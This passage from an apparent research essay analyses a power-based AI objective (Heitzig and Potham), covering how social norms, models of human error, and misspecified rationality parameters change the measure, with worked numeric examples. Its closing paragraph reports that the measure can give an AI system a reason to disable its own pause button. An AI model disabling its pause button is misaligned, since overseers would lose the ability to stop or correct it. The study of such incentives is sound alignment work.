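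A norm usually belongs in several of these places, which makes it easy to count the same restraint twice. Ana may walk past the kitchen out of habit because somebody once turned her away. If a designer estimates her habit from how often she walks past, and then adds a fear of the staff to explain the same behaviour, the model will represent her as more timid than she is.

### Norms that add options

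In the supplement to their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham describe a street where several people and a robot are driving. Everyone can keep to the right or to the left, and a collision takes away much of people's later power. The norm is to keep right. Most people in the robot's model expect others to follow the norm, so keeping right is much better for them wherever they want to go. Bicchieri would call this a convention, but Heitzig and Potham use "social norm" for conventions too.

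The paper's example has no numbers, so suppose Ana must pass one oncoming driver to get anywhere. If other people keep right half the time, she passes safely half the time whichever side she picks. If they keep right with probability 0.95 and she does too, she passes safely 95% of the time. Every capability that depends on passing safely therefore rises by a factor of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. If this applies to all her goals, her power at ζ = 2 rises by 2 × log₂ 1.9, or about 1.85 bits. Multiplying the number of places she can reach for sure by about 3.6 would give the same gain.

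The gain is about 3.7 bits with two oncoming drivers, since each would otherwise be a separate hazard. The gain from one driver falls to about 1.67 bits if Ana is Boltzmann-rational with β = 3, because she occasionally keeps left by mistake. The norm also causes a small loss. Anyone who wants to drive safely down the left side of the street now succeeds 5% of the time instead of 50%, but few people have that goal for its own sake.

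Norms that require people to act against their immediate interest are harder to fit into the model. Suppose visitors to the workshop should spend a few minutes tidying before they start, which delays them by one step at a discount factor of 0.9. If the others tidy, Ana finds the tools she needs on 90% of evenings, and otherwise on 40%. Her own tidying helps only the people who come after her. Her capability for each of her projects is then:

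| | Others tidy | Others don't tidy |
|---|---|---|
| Ana tidies | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Ana doesn't tidy | 0.90 | 0.40 |

If everyone tidies, Ana's capability is 0.81 instead of 0.40, which adds about 2 bits at ζ = 2. But she always does slightly better by leaving the tidying to others. When others tidy, the Boltzmann model predicts that she will tidy on only 43% of evenings, and only because it treats tidying as a small mistake. If everybody behaved like that, the norm would probably not last.

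The deliberate part of the model leaves out Bicchieri's normative expectation, the belief that others think one ought to conform. The modelled Ana compares only her chances of reaching her goal, so other people's disapproval affects her decision only if they are likely to act on it. A designer could represent the missing motive as a habit, or with the bias that Heitzig and Potham's 2025 supplement allows for each action.

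Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, give their simulated agents a motive of this kind. Whenever an agent breaks a norm, its reward falls by a fixed penalty, weighted by how sure the agent is that the norm exists. If not tidying lowered Ana's reward by 0.2 in this way, she would tidy on 58% of evenings. Software that used such a penalty to predict her behaviour should still leave it out of C, because feeling guilty does not make her any less likely to finish her project.

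### Norms that remove options

Suppose Ana could attain eight goals in the building for sure, which gives her 3 bits of power if we ignore discounting and the starting state. Now suppose a norm deters her from the four goals that involve staff areas, so that even if she had one of them, she would pursue it successfully only one time in ten. At ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × 1² + 4 × 0.1² = 4.04, so her power is about 2.01 bits.

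The norm has already lowered her score almost as much as locking the four doors would, so she would lose only another 0.01 bits if the software actually locked them. Software that took the norm as fixed would have almost no reason to keep those doors unlocked, while persuading people to drop the norm would raise her score by nearly one bit.

But perhaps Ana stays out of the staff areas because she wants to. She likes the staff to have some peace, and would walk in without hesitation if she ever wanted something else more. Her capability for each of the four goals is then 1, since C describes what she would achieve if she had the goal, and her power is still 3 bits. She behaves the same way tonight on either reading, so we cannot tell from her behaviour whether the norm has reduced her power. That depends on what she would do if her goals changed.

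Averaging the two readings still requires somebody to decide how likely each one is. If the software assigns them equal probability, Ana's capability for each of the four goals is 0.55 and her power is 2.38 bits. The result determines how much effort the software should put into freeing Ana from a restraint she may welcome.

The measure therefore needs a judgement about which restraints are a person's own. Bicchieri's definition suggests asking whether Ana would walk into the kitchen if she learned that nobody minded. If she would, her restraint depended on a norm; if not, it came from her own values. This test separates the two motives fairly well, but it does not show whether she would want to be rid of the restraint. She may stay out only because the staff would mind, and still care a lot about not annoying them.

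Sen's capability approach distinguishes someone who is fasting from someone who is starving. They eat equally little, but only the person who is fasting could eat if they chose to. The fasting person's C for eating a meal is therefore close to 1, and the starving person's is close to 0. A restraint that Ana could drop at will is like a fast, so it doesn't reduce what she can do.

Sen and the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns also use the term *conversion factor* for anything that affects how far a person can turn a resource into a real ability. Some conversion factors are personal, such as physical condition and skill, some are environmental, such as the state of the roads, and some are social, such as norms. A bicycle gives a woman little mobility if the people around her do not accept women cycling alone. An unlocked kitchen is also a resource, and the norm about visitors lowers Ana's capability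 for using it from 1 to 0.1.

Treating norms as conversion factors puts them among a person's circumstances, which a government or an assistant might try to change. This seems right for the cyclist, but less obviously right for someone who keeps a religious rule about food and would not want an assistant to list it as an obstacle. Whether a person accepts a norm is not a reliable guide to whether it is an obstacle, because, as Sen stresses, people who have long gone without something may stop wanting it. A woman who has never been allowed to cycle may sincerely say that she has no wish to. The capability approach explains why her lack of interest should not settle the matter, but it leaves people to argue about each norm.

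### Whether the AI system would follow norms

Heitzig and Potham expect an AI system that uses their measure to follow helpful social norms without a separate rule requiring it. They assume the system has a correct model of people, in which most people expect most others to follow the norm and therefore follow it themselves, because doing so makes them more likely to attain most of their goals. If the system broke the norm, it would harm some of these people or upset their plans, which would reduce their power. They present this as a hypothesis in the 2026 paper, "without formal analysis".

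The street example supports the argument and shows how much depends on the model of the human. When many people are driving, the robot keeps right to avoid collisions. Suppose instead that Ana is the only other driver. Under the 2025 model, she expects the robot to take whichever side is worse for her, so she chooses a side more or less at random. If the robot commits to one side, she will probably match it, so either side works equally well. The robot has a reason to commit to the right only if Ana keeps right out of habit.

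In one respect, the argument is stronger for a system that increases everyone's power than for a person. Ana is tempted to skip the tidying because later visitors would have to deal with the mess. The system also counts what those visitors lose, so it would tidy whenever their gain outweighed the delay to the person it was helping.

The measure does not extend easily to norms that nobody needs to attain a goal. In many churches, for example, men take off their hats, but if a robot kept its hat on, nobody would be any less able to pray, sing or leave. Under the measure, the robot has a reason to take the hat off only if the human model predicts that people will respond in a way that matters, such as refusing to deal with it. Offence that does not change behaviour has no effect on C unless the list of possible goals includes not being offended.

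A norm can also help most people while harming a few. Suppose 100 people use the building each evening, and each can effectively attain four goals, which gives each person 2 bits of power. A norm of silence in the hall would raise this to five goals for 99 of them. The other person, Mira, is blind and finds her way by asking. If nobody speaks, she can attain only one goal, so her power falls to 0 bits.

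With the inequality parameter ξ at 1, Heitzig and Potham's measure for a group improves when the sum of 1 divided by each person's effective number of goals falls. The sum is 100/4 = 25 without the norm and 99/5 + 1/1 = 20.8 with it, so silence scores better. This would still be true if six people were in Mira's position, but not if seven were.

This setting protects a person's last choice, but not small gains for 99 other people. The axioms allow any positive ξ, but the measure would reject the norm if ξ were above about 2.8.

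The system could speak to Mira and otherwise stay quiet, rather than enforce silence strictly or abolish it. If that kept her at four goals and disturbed the others enough to lower them from 5 to 4.9, the sum would be about 20.5, slightly better than under strict silence. A system using the measure would therefore follow the norm as a means to people's goals and break it for someone who needed an exception, which most people would want. But visitors who hear the software talking may conclude that silence no longer matters, and the calculation includes the resulting loss only if the human model predicts this change in their expectations.

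### Inferring norms from behaviour

A designer could write down a few norms, but a system that works among strangers would have to learn most of them. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, start from the observation that a norm applies to everyone in a situation, whereas desires belong to individuals. Watching several people can therefore give evidence of a norm that is not available from watching one person.

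Suppose that without a norm against using the kitchen, half of all visitors would like tea and always go in, and the other half would never go in. With the norm, only one visitor in ten would ever go in. The software starts with even odds on whether the norm exists. If Ana walks past the kitchen ten times, the probability of a norm rises to 64% the first time and then stays there, because she may just dislike tea. If ten different visitors each walk past once, it rises to 99.7%.

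This calculation assumes that the visitors' tastes are independent. If the kitchen smelled of drains, all ten would stay out even without a norm, so telling a norm from a shared preference takes further evidence, such as enforcement. If a staff member asks a visitor to leave, this suggests a norm even though the visitor has just broken it.

Tan and Ong tested whether people reason like this. They showed 200 participants in the United States two short stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on the table in a restaurant with a place for returning trays, and Casey, who has seen this, may ask Bailey to return it. In the other, Avery drops paper in the street in front of Darcy. Some participants estimated how likely the norm was in general and how norms and desires influence each other and people's actions. Tan and Ong used these estimates to set up several models. Other participants judged which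 norms and desires were likely after seeing what the characters did. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and those judgements, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

| Assumption about how norms work | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect desires, and both affect actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms and desires affect actions independently | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
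| Only desires matter | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Only norms matter | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In both stories, participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after someone broke it, and more likely again after someone enforced it. The evidence about how norms work is less clear. The model that did best on the tray story did worst of the three complete models on the litter story. On the tray story, a model without norms also matched participants' judgements as well as the most complete model did.

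Participants' estimates of what Bailey and Avery wanted depended on whether the norm existed. Their estimates of what the characters would do also depended on it, even when the characters' desires were held fixed. Participants seem to have assumed that people partly adopt norms as their own wishes and partly just obey them. If so, Ana's reluctance to enter the kitchen may come from both a norm and her own preference, and software that must label it as one or the other will misdescribe her.

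Oldenburg and Tan apply the same idea to agents that have to act on the norms they infer. Each agent in their simulation assumes that everyone shares a set of norms and mostly follows it while pursuing their own interests. When an agent sees others pass up something it would expect them to want, it raises the probability of a norm that would explain this.

The agents gather apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. The norms are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory, and obligations with a deadline. For example, agents in the cleaning role may have to clean the river within 20 steps once more than 30% of it is polluted. An agent that is unsure which norms exist can follow those whose probability exceeds a threshold, or it can draw a set of norms at random according to their probabilities and follow that set for a while.

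Oldenburg and Tan report that their agents learned norms from orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn from sanctions by trial and error. Norms also survived as new agents replaced experienced ones, and groups that began with different beliefs could settle on a common set. In these simulations, the agents can observe everything and the designers chose the language that defines the possible rules, so the results do not show that the method would work on the norms of a public building.

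The method simplifies by having each agent treat the others as if they knew the norms for certain, so that it doesn't have to work out their beliefs. This assumption is false when the others are only guessing, and then a mistake can spread. Suppose an assistant wrongly suspects that visitors may not use the kitchen and steers people away from it. New visitors who see others avoiding the kitchen will take this as evidence of a norm and follow it. Their behavior would give later visitors more evidence, and the norm that the assistant wrongly suspected would become real.

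In 2024, Joel Leibo and colleagues proposed a theory of appropriateness, which Heitzig and Potham cite but do not build into their formulas. According to this theory, people often decide what to do by asking, in effect, what a person like them does in a situation like this one. They complete a familiar pattern rather than compare the values of their options, and other people's approval and disapproval keep the patterns in place. In Heitzig and Potham's mixture, such a person would act almost entirely on the default policy, and raising β would hardly help them. The default policy would have to cover every kind of situation, so it is important to find a source from which a system could learn that many patterns.

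### What language models know about norms

Large language models are an obvious candidate for modelling social norms, because people constantly describe their norms in writing. Heitzig and Potham assume that systems based on such models already understand social norms. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) quantify part of this claim in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*.

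The researchers made 555 scenarios by combining 37 everyday behaviours, such as laughing, reading or using a phone, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus or a church. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario had about 40 ratings. In 2025 the researchers asked four language models to estimate the average rating that Americans would give. They asked each question five times and averaged the answers.

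| Model | Share of variation in average ratings explained | Average error on the 0–9 scale | Participants further from the average than the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 89% | 0.68 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not given here | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The comparison with people somewhat favours the models, because they had to predict the average while the participants gave their own ratings. A participant who knew that most Americans disapprove of kissing at the cinema, but did not mind it, would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people judging appropriateness are largely reporting what they take the shared standard to be. That is plausible, but finding out how far ahead the models are would require a study that also asked people to predict the average. The participants also had to give whole numbers,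 though this matters little. When the researchers rounded the models' answers too, each model still came closer to the average than at least 96% of participants.

The models' mistakes are more worrying for a measure of power than one would expect from their average error. People rated reading in church at 6.43 on average, and GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73. Strimling and colleagues think that participants had hymns and prayers in mind, while the model interpreted "reading" as reading a book of one's own. All four models also rated mumbling at the cinema too low, perhaps because they did not account for it being the considerate way to talk there. An assistant whose human model contained the mistake about church would treat a churchgoer as deterred from reading there, which she does every week. As in the example of the eight goals, a norm that exists only in the model can almost completely remove an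 option from the measure.

Checking against a second model would catch only some of these errors, because the errors of any two models were positively correlated across the 555 scenarios, with coefficients between 0.29 and 0.60. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated reading in church too low, but GPT-5 rated it too high.

Even a perfect prediction of these ratings would provide only part of the information needed to compute the measure. The ratings are close to Bicchieri's normative expectations. A human model also has to predict what people do, which may be quite different, and how likely someone with a particular goal is to go ahead despite the norm. An appropriateness rating of 3 for using the staff kitchen does not determine whether Ana's capability there is 0.1 or 0.8. A middling average can mean that everyone gives a middling rating or that people are sharply divided. If they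 are divided, the norm Ana faces depends on who is present.

All the ratings came from the United States, and the researchers told the models to predict American answers. They warn that the models might be worse at predicting the everyday norms of culturally distant societies, though they did not test this. Designers would be most tempted to rely on a language model in those societies, where the people affected would also be least likely to have written its training text.

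## Learning how people err, and what a wrong model costs

Ana's power depends on how she would act under each possible goal, not on which goal she has tonight. Nobody can infer how she would act from her behaviour without knowing what she wanted when they watched her. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore affects both routes, because behaviour alone determines neither the planner nor the goals.

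Suppose the software has recorded Ana choosing the reading room on 70 evenings and the workshop on 30. At least four explanations of her choices fit this record. The table treats each evening as a single choice, ignores discounting and the hall, and sets ζ = 2.

| Account of Ana | C for the reading room | C for the workshop | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her goal varies and she never errs | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
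| She always wants the workshop, but habit takes her to the reading room on 70% of evenings | 1 | 0.3 | 0.12 bits |
| She always wants the reading room and errs 30% of the time | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.03 bits |
| She always wants the workshop and errs 70% of the time | 0.3 | 0.3 | −2.47 bits |

The last two rows assume that Ana would err equally often if she wanted the other room. She has never wanted it, so the record contains no evidence for this. If the Ana in the third row would always find the workshop when she wanted it, her power would be 0.58 bits instead of −0.03.

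Observing her for another thousand evenings would only give the software a more precise estimate of how often she goes to each room. It needs outside information to choose between the accounts, and researchers have tried to supply this through lists of known errors and through tasks whose goals they already know.

### Explaining behaviour by known errors

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes software that checks for two kinds of human error. People can have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed restaurant is open. They can also be inconsistent over time, preferring $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but taking the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

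*Hyperbolic discounting* produces this reversal by dividing the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, and someone values a vegetarian café at 12 and a doughnut shop on the way at 6. At the start, the shop is two steps away and the café four, so their discounted values are 6/3 = 2 and 12/5 = 2.4, and the person sets off for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnuts are worth 6 and the café, now two steps away, is worth 4.

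A *naive* person walks past the shop and gives in because they don't foresee this change of mind, while a *sophisticated* one foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Evans and colleagues built both types into a model and used it to infer preferences, beliefs and impatience together. In one test, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, reaching the café by the long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency would infer a preference for doughnuts and treat the trip to the café as noise.

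The researchers showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 27 of them (54%) also thought that the person preferred the café, which is weak evidence that this inference is the natural one. A separate experiment supports the approach better. Its 120 participants knew that the person had accurate beliefs and had usually chosen the café before, and they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of the odd routes. Other participants, who did not have this information, more often mentioned false beliefs or simple preferences, and the model ranked the explanations similarly.

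All these tests compare the software with human judges, who may be wrong too. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard of comparison as a priority for later work. The software can recognise only the errors on its list, so it will mistake any other bias for unusual tastes or a lot of noise.

In the measure of power, the designer would instead have to represent the temptation of the doughnut shop as a habit. A goal-conditioned model gives a person one goal at a time, so someone whose goal is to reach the café has no use for doughnuts. A new path around the shop would then make it easier for a sophisticated person, who would take it, to reach the café, but would not help a naive person.

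Errors can make goals easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a person standing near a dangerous hole, with a reward in each of two directions. A rational person backs away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals the preference.

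To benefit from this, the observer has to know that the person is an optimist. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy did much worse than modelling the bias correctly, and that an observer who made this mistake could do better by not watching the person at all. The benefit they found also applies only to the first route. Knowing which reward the optimist wants doesn't improve a measure that ignores actual goals. Such a measure reflects only that people who take chances near holes are less likely to get where they are going.

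### Learning the planner itself

A designer could try to learn from data how a person turns goals into actions, instead of listing biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, explain why this is attractive. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. Software that explained all of this by impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

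Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, which predicts what a person will do given a map and a set of rewards. They tested it on twelve simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids. One never erred, five had a bias such as impatience or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these.

The first method trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then held the network fixed and adjusted the rewards in 1,000 further tasks until the predictions matched the behaviour. The second method, which had no known rewards, began with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. The researchers judged each method by how much of the available reward an assistant would earn if it acted on the inferred rewards. They also checked how well each method predicted the person's moves after the walls had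 changed.

| Method | Reward earned, average over twelve people | Reward earned, unerring person | Moves predicted, unerring person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the person never errs | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
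| Learn both, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Use an exact planner instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but the fifth row suggests that data alone may not be enough. Without the initial assumption that people are nearly rational, the method predicted the unerring person's moves better than any other but learned almost nothing about what that person wanted, as one would expect from Christiano's argument. The exact planner in the last row did the reverse, though moves in these grids are hard to predict because several are often equally good.

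The last row also shows the drawback of flexibility. The exact method earned 98.1% when the person planned without error, about 11 points more than the method that learned from known rewards. But it earned only 8.7% when the person was noisy, compared with 91.4% for the learned planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that designers need something between the two, at least until neural networks become better at planning.

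They worked only with simulated people. They also assumed that a person plans the same way in all sufficiently similar tasks, which they call a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. The assumption is particularly strong for the measure of power, which requires modelling how a person would plan for goals they have never had.

People also get better with practice, so even one person at one task may not have a fixed planner. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer can infer the preferences of someone who is still learning how to act. They consider learners whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero, and learners who gradually approach Boltzmann-rational behaviour. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that in other cases no guarantee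 is possible.

Learning also affects the measure. Suppose Ana took the wrong turn on 40% of her first fifty visits and 5% of the next fifty. Software that pooled all the visits would estimate an error rate of 22.5% and give her 0.26 bits for a choice of two rooms, whereas her present error rate of 5% gives her 0.85 bits. The software might then focus on signs she no longer needs.

### Fitting a single number

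A more modest plan is to keep Boltzmann rationality and estimate only β. A wrong β should in principle do little harm to reward inference, because rescaling the inferred rewards compensates for it, but this requires plenty of data and no limits on the rewards. With few answers and a restricted list of candidate rewards, β determines how much weight the software gives each answer.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied this case in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). They noted that researchers usually use the same β for every kind of feedback, although steering a robot through a task may be much harder than saying which of two routes is better. To estimate β, they gave a simulated person four known reward functions and collected five pieces of feedback for each. They then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces. When the feedback was poor,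 the fitted β led to much better inferences than a default of 1, and about as good as those made with the true value.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose Ana slips and picks an option worth 1 less to her than the best one. Under her true reward function, this choice has a probability of at most 0.37 at β = 1 and at most 0.007 at β = 5, so at the higher value a single slip can almost rule out that function. If she never errs, her true reward function remains among the best explanations at any β, though a low value leaves the software less certain. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who cannot estimate β well to choose a low value.

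They also tested people with biases that no value of β describes. Fitting β helped with short-sighted people and people who attend mainly to the most intense moments. It did not help with optimists, partly because the best value for an optimist changed from one reward function to another. Even when fitting β helped, a model of the true bias often did far better.

The researchers then ran a small study with seven people, who guided a character around a grid with slippery controls and also compared pairs of routes. Fitting β improved what the software learned from the difficult steering task but not from the easy comparisons. It helped most when the software could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people are too few to say much about people in general, but the pattern makes sense, since a default β harms learning most where people make the most mistakes.

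### When the model is nearly right

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one about this.

The discouraging theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle at which someone walks. For any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function the software gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct this person by changing the probabilities of just the actions that the software observed. If Ana left the hall at an angle of 31.7 degrees, the imagined person would be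 far more likely to choose angles extremely close to 31.7, but only if she had one particular, quite different reward function. Her behaviour would hardly change overall, but the observation would now be evidence for that other reward function. Real people are unlikely to err in such a contrived way.

The encouraging theorem excludes such cases by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if raising some reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the human model, so a more accurate model lowers that limit. The model's error is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how poorly one probability distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another.

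However, the guarantee can be very loose. Hong and colleagues also give an upper bound on the divergence when the software uses the wrong discount factor. If the person has four actions, rewards no larger than 1 and a discount factor of 0.8, and the software uses 0.9, the bound is 40. A model that gave all four actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most 1.4. The theorem therefore guarantees that the error will shrink as the model improves, but not that it will be small for any model a designer is likely to have.

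Hong and colleagues' experiments give some reassurance about realistic errors. In three grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too little about the future, and small errors in the observer's model of them led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the observer's model step by step from a nearly perfect player towards this program, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell.

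This is a favourable test, because each step improved the model in every respect. A real designer might correct one bias and leave another that had been offsetting it. The observer also had to infer only one number, and the theory assumes that the data would identify a single reward function if the model of the human were correct.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate concluded that, without that assumption, even mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and a follow-up the next year, they worked out how far people can depart from the standard models before those rewards become unreliable.

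This can happen when the discount factor is wrong. Suppose the software uses a discount factor of 0.5 for Ana when hers is really 0.9. For any reward function that explains her behaviour at 0.5, reward shaping produces a second one that explains it equally well. For example, the second function can add 5 when she enters the courtyard and subtract 10 when she leaves it a step later. At 0.5 the two changes cancel. At her real discount factor, the later loss is worth 9 on entry, so the second function gives every crossing a net value of −4. Shaping with numbers a hundred times larger would make it −400. A slightly wrong model can therefore make dangerous an ambiguity that would otherwise be harmless, and the software cannot detect the problem from her behaviour.

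### What a wrong model does to the measure

The measure of power, C, is less fragile than inference in one respect. It averages over everything a person might do, so it can't depend heavily on one exact action. If the model puts at most 1% of the probability on the wrong actions at each step, its estimate of C for a goal ten steps away will be off by at most about 0.1. Hong and colleagues' contrived person would hardly affect the estimate.

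But this protection requires the model to be nearly right for every possible goal. Inference can succeed if the model describes a person well while she pursues the goals she actually has. The measure also includes goals she has never had, and watching her cannot reveal errors in how the model describes her pursuing them.

A wrong estimate of β can greatly reduce a person's power even when the model has the right form. Suppose the software decides how many options to offer Ana, and each leads to a different result that could be her goal. Each added option lets her pursue another goal, but it also makes a Boltzmann-rational person more likely to choose wrongly. According to Heitzig and Potham, about e^β − 1 options give her the most power when ζ = 2. Software that assumes β = 4 will therefore offer her 54. If her β is really 2, she finds the option she wants only 12% of the time and has −0.31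 bits of power. With six options, the best number for β = 2, she would have 1.09 bits.

The advice to choose a low β when in doubt does not apply here. If the software is set to β = 2 and Ana's β is really 4, it offers six options and she has 2.33 bits, instead of the 3.80 she would have with 54. Underestimating and overestimating β each reduce her power by about 1.4 bits, and the losses would be exactly equal if the number of options did not have to be whole. Overestimating β makes her power negative only because this example does not count the starting state as a goal. If it did, Ana with β = 2 would have 0.85 bits with 54 options and 1.65 with six.

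Suppose two people share one menu, one with β = 2 and the other with β = 4. If the software combines their power using Heitzig and Potham's formula at ξ = 1, the best menu has ten options. This is much closer to the less reliable chooser's ideal number than to the other person's, because the formula gives more weight to the person with less power.

Choosing the wrong form of model can do more harm than choosing the wrong β. With two buttons, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 2 presses the wrong one 12% of the time. Another person might press a wrong button 12% of the time however many buttons there were, perhaps because clear labels make every button equally easy to find. We could not distinguish these two people by testing them with only two buttons.

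| Options offered | Power at β = 2 | Power at β = 4 | Power with a fixed error rate of 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 bits | 0.95 bits | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 1.09 bits | 2.33 bits | 2.22 bits |
| 54 | −0.31 bits | 3.80 bits | 5.39 bits |

With 54 options, the two models that agreed on the two-button test differ by 5.7 bits. No menu is too long for the person with the fixed error rate. A designer should therefore test people on menus about as long as those the software may offer, since even a very accurate estimate of β from the two-button test would not show which model fits.

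### Models trained on many people's choices

A designer might hope to avoid choosing a formula by using a model trained on many kinds of human decisions. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned a large language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised psychological models they compared it with.

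This data is promising for a goal-conditioned model because researchers in many of these experiments told participants what would earn them points or money. The researchers therefore knew roughly what participants were trying to do, but nobody knows this about Ana when she walks through the hall.

To calculate C, though, a model has to generate a whole course of action from a goal, without seeing what the person did at each step, rather than just predict the next choice. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova et al., 2025) found that Centaur predicted well but that the behaviour it generated by itself differed systematically from people's. Small errors of this kind accumulate along a path, and they would accumulate differently in a building with different doors.

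Ordinary language models may overestimate how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked several models to predict people's choices between gambles. The predicted choices were closer than people's real choices to those that would maximise expected winnings. When the models had to infer preferences from choices, however, they agreed well with human judges, who also tend to assume that other people are rational. A language model could therefore overestimate what people can do and still seem sensible to everyone who checked its judgements. In the menu example, that mistake leads to 54 options for someone who can cope with six. The study covered models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones should be tested before anybody relies on them or rejects them because of this bias.

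### Finding out by assigning goals

Some critics object that most of the difficulty of aligning AI systems with human interests lies in modelling human irrationality. If so, a measure of power that needs such a model leaves most of that difficulty unsolved. Defenders of empowerment have replied that the system need not adopt people's limited view of the world. For example, a small child sees a fence at the top of the stairs only as an obstacle, but a system that understands falls better would put the fence up, because an injury would take away far more of the child's options than the fence does.

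The reply is right about whose knowledge should determine the consequences, but the system also has to predict what the child will do. If it assumed the child would always step carefully, it would count the fence only as a restriction. It needs a model of the child's errors to account for the fence's benefit.

The critics' objection is still too strong, because the measure poses an easier problem than inference does. It depends on how often people succeed when they have a given goal, which an experimenter can investigate by assigning the goal. Suppose somebody asks each of the four Anas from the start of this section to go to the reading room 20 times and to the workshop 20 times. The unerring Ana arrives every time. The one with the habit reaches the reading room 20 times and the workshop about 6 times. The third reaches each room about 14 times, and the fourth reaches each about 6 times.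 A single afternoon of these trials can therefore distinguish the four Anas, even though their ordinary behaviour was identical.

For a building as it stands, the share of successful trips estimates C directly, apart from discounting, so the experimenter would not need a planner. The software needs one to predict what would happen if it opened another door or put up a sign. The experimenter can test those predictions too, by making the change and assigning the goals again.

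Such experiments need more trials than one might expect. Someone with β = 4 chooses correctly between two buttons ten times in a row 83% of the time, but someone with β = 2 still does so 28% of the time, so such a streak is only weak evidence for the higher β. Small samples also inflate estimates of power at ζ = 2, because squaring gives more weight to lucky results. If Ana could attain each of 100 goals with probability 0.1, the effective number of goals would be 1. An uncorrected estimate from five trials per goal would average 2.8, or about 1.5 bits of power instead of 0.

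Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration also assumes people adopt the goals they are given, and that it may be difficult to "incept" a reward function into someone's head outside settings such as driving simulators. Paying people for success helps, but someone who is paid to find the workshop may look at the map more carefully than someone who simply wants to go there. If she succeeds more often in the experiment than in ordinary life, the software will overestimate what she can do.

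Social norms are harder still to measure this way. If an experimenter asks Ana to fetch a cup of tea from the staff kitchen, she has an excuse to go in and no longer expects blame. Her success would show that she can find the kettle, but it would be little evidence of whether she would go in for tea of her own. Asking only for tea and letting her choose where to get it would preserve more of the norm's effect.

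Many important goals, such as emigrating, leaving a marriage or starting a business, are impossible or wrong to assign to a random sample of people. To estimate how many people would succeed at them, a designer has to either study people who chose the goal themselves, who probably differ from those who did not, or extrapolate from errands such as finding a workshop. Experiments can show how well a model extrapolates from one errand to another, but not whether it also works for major life decisions.

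## What the human model makes an AI system do

Heitzig and Potham's measure gives an AI system a reason to shorten menus, ask for confirmation, make promises and sometimes disable its own pause button. How far the system goes depends on the errors and choices that the human model predicts. Heitzig and Potham derive these results analytically, for situations with one person and a few states.

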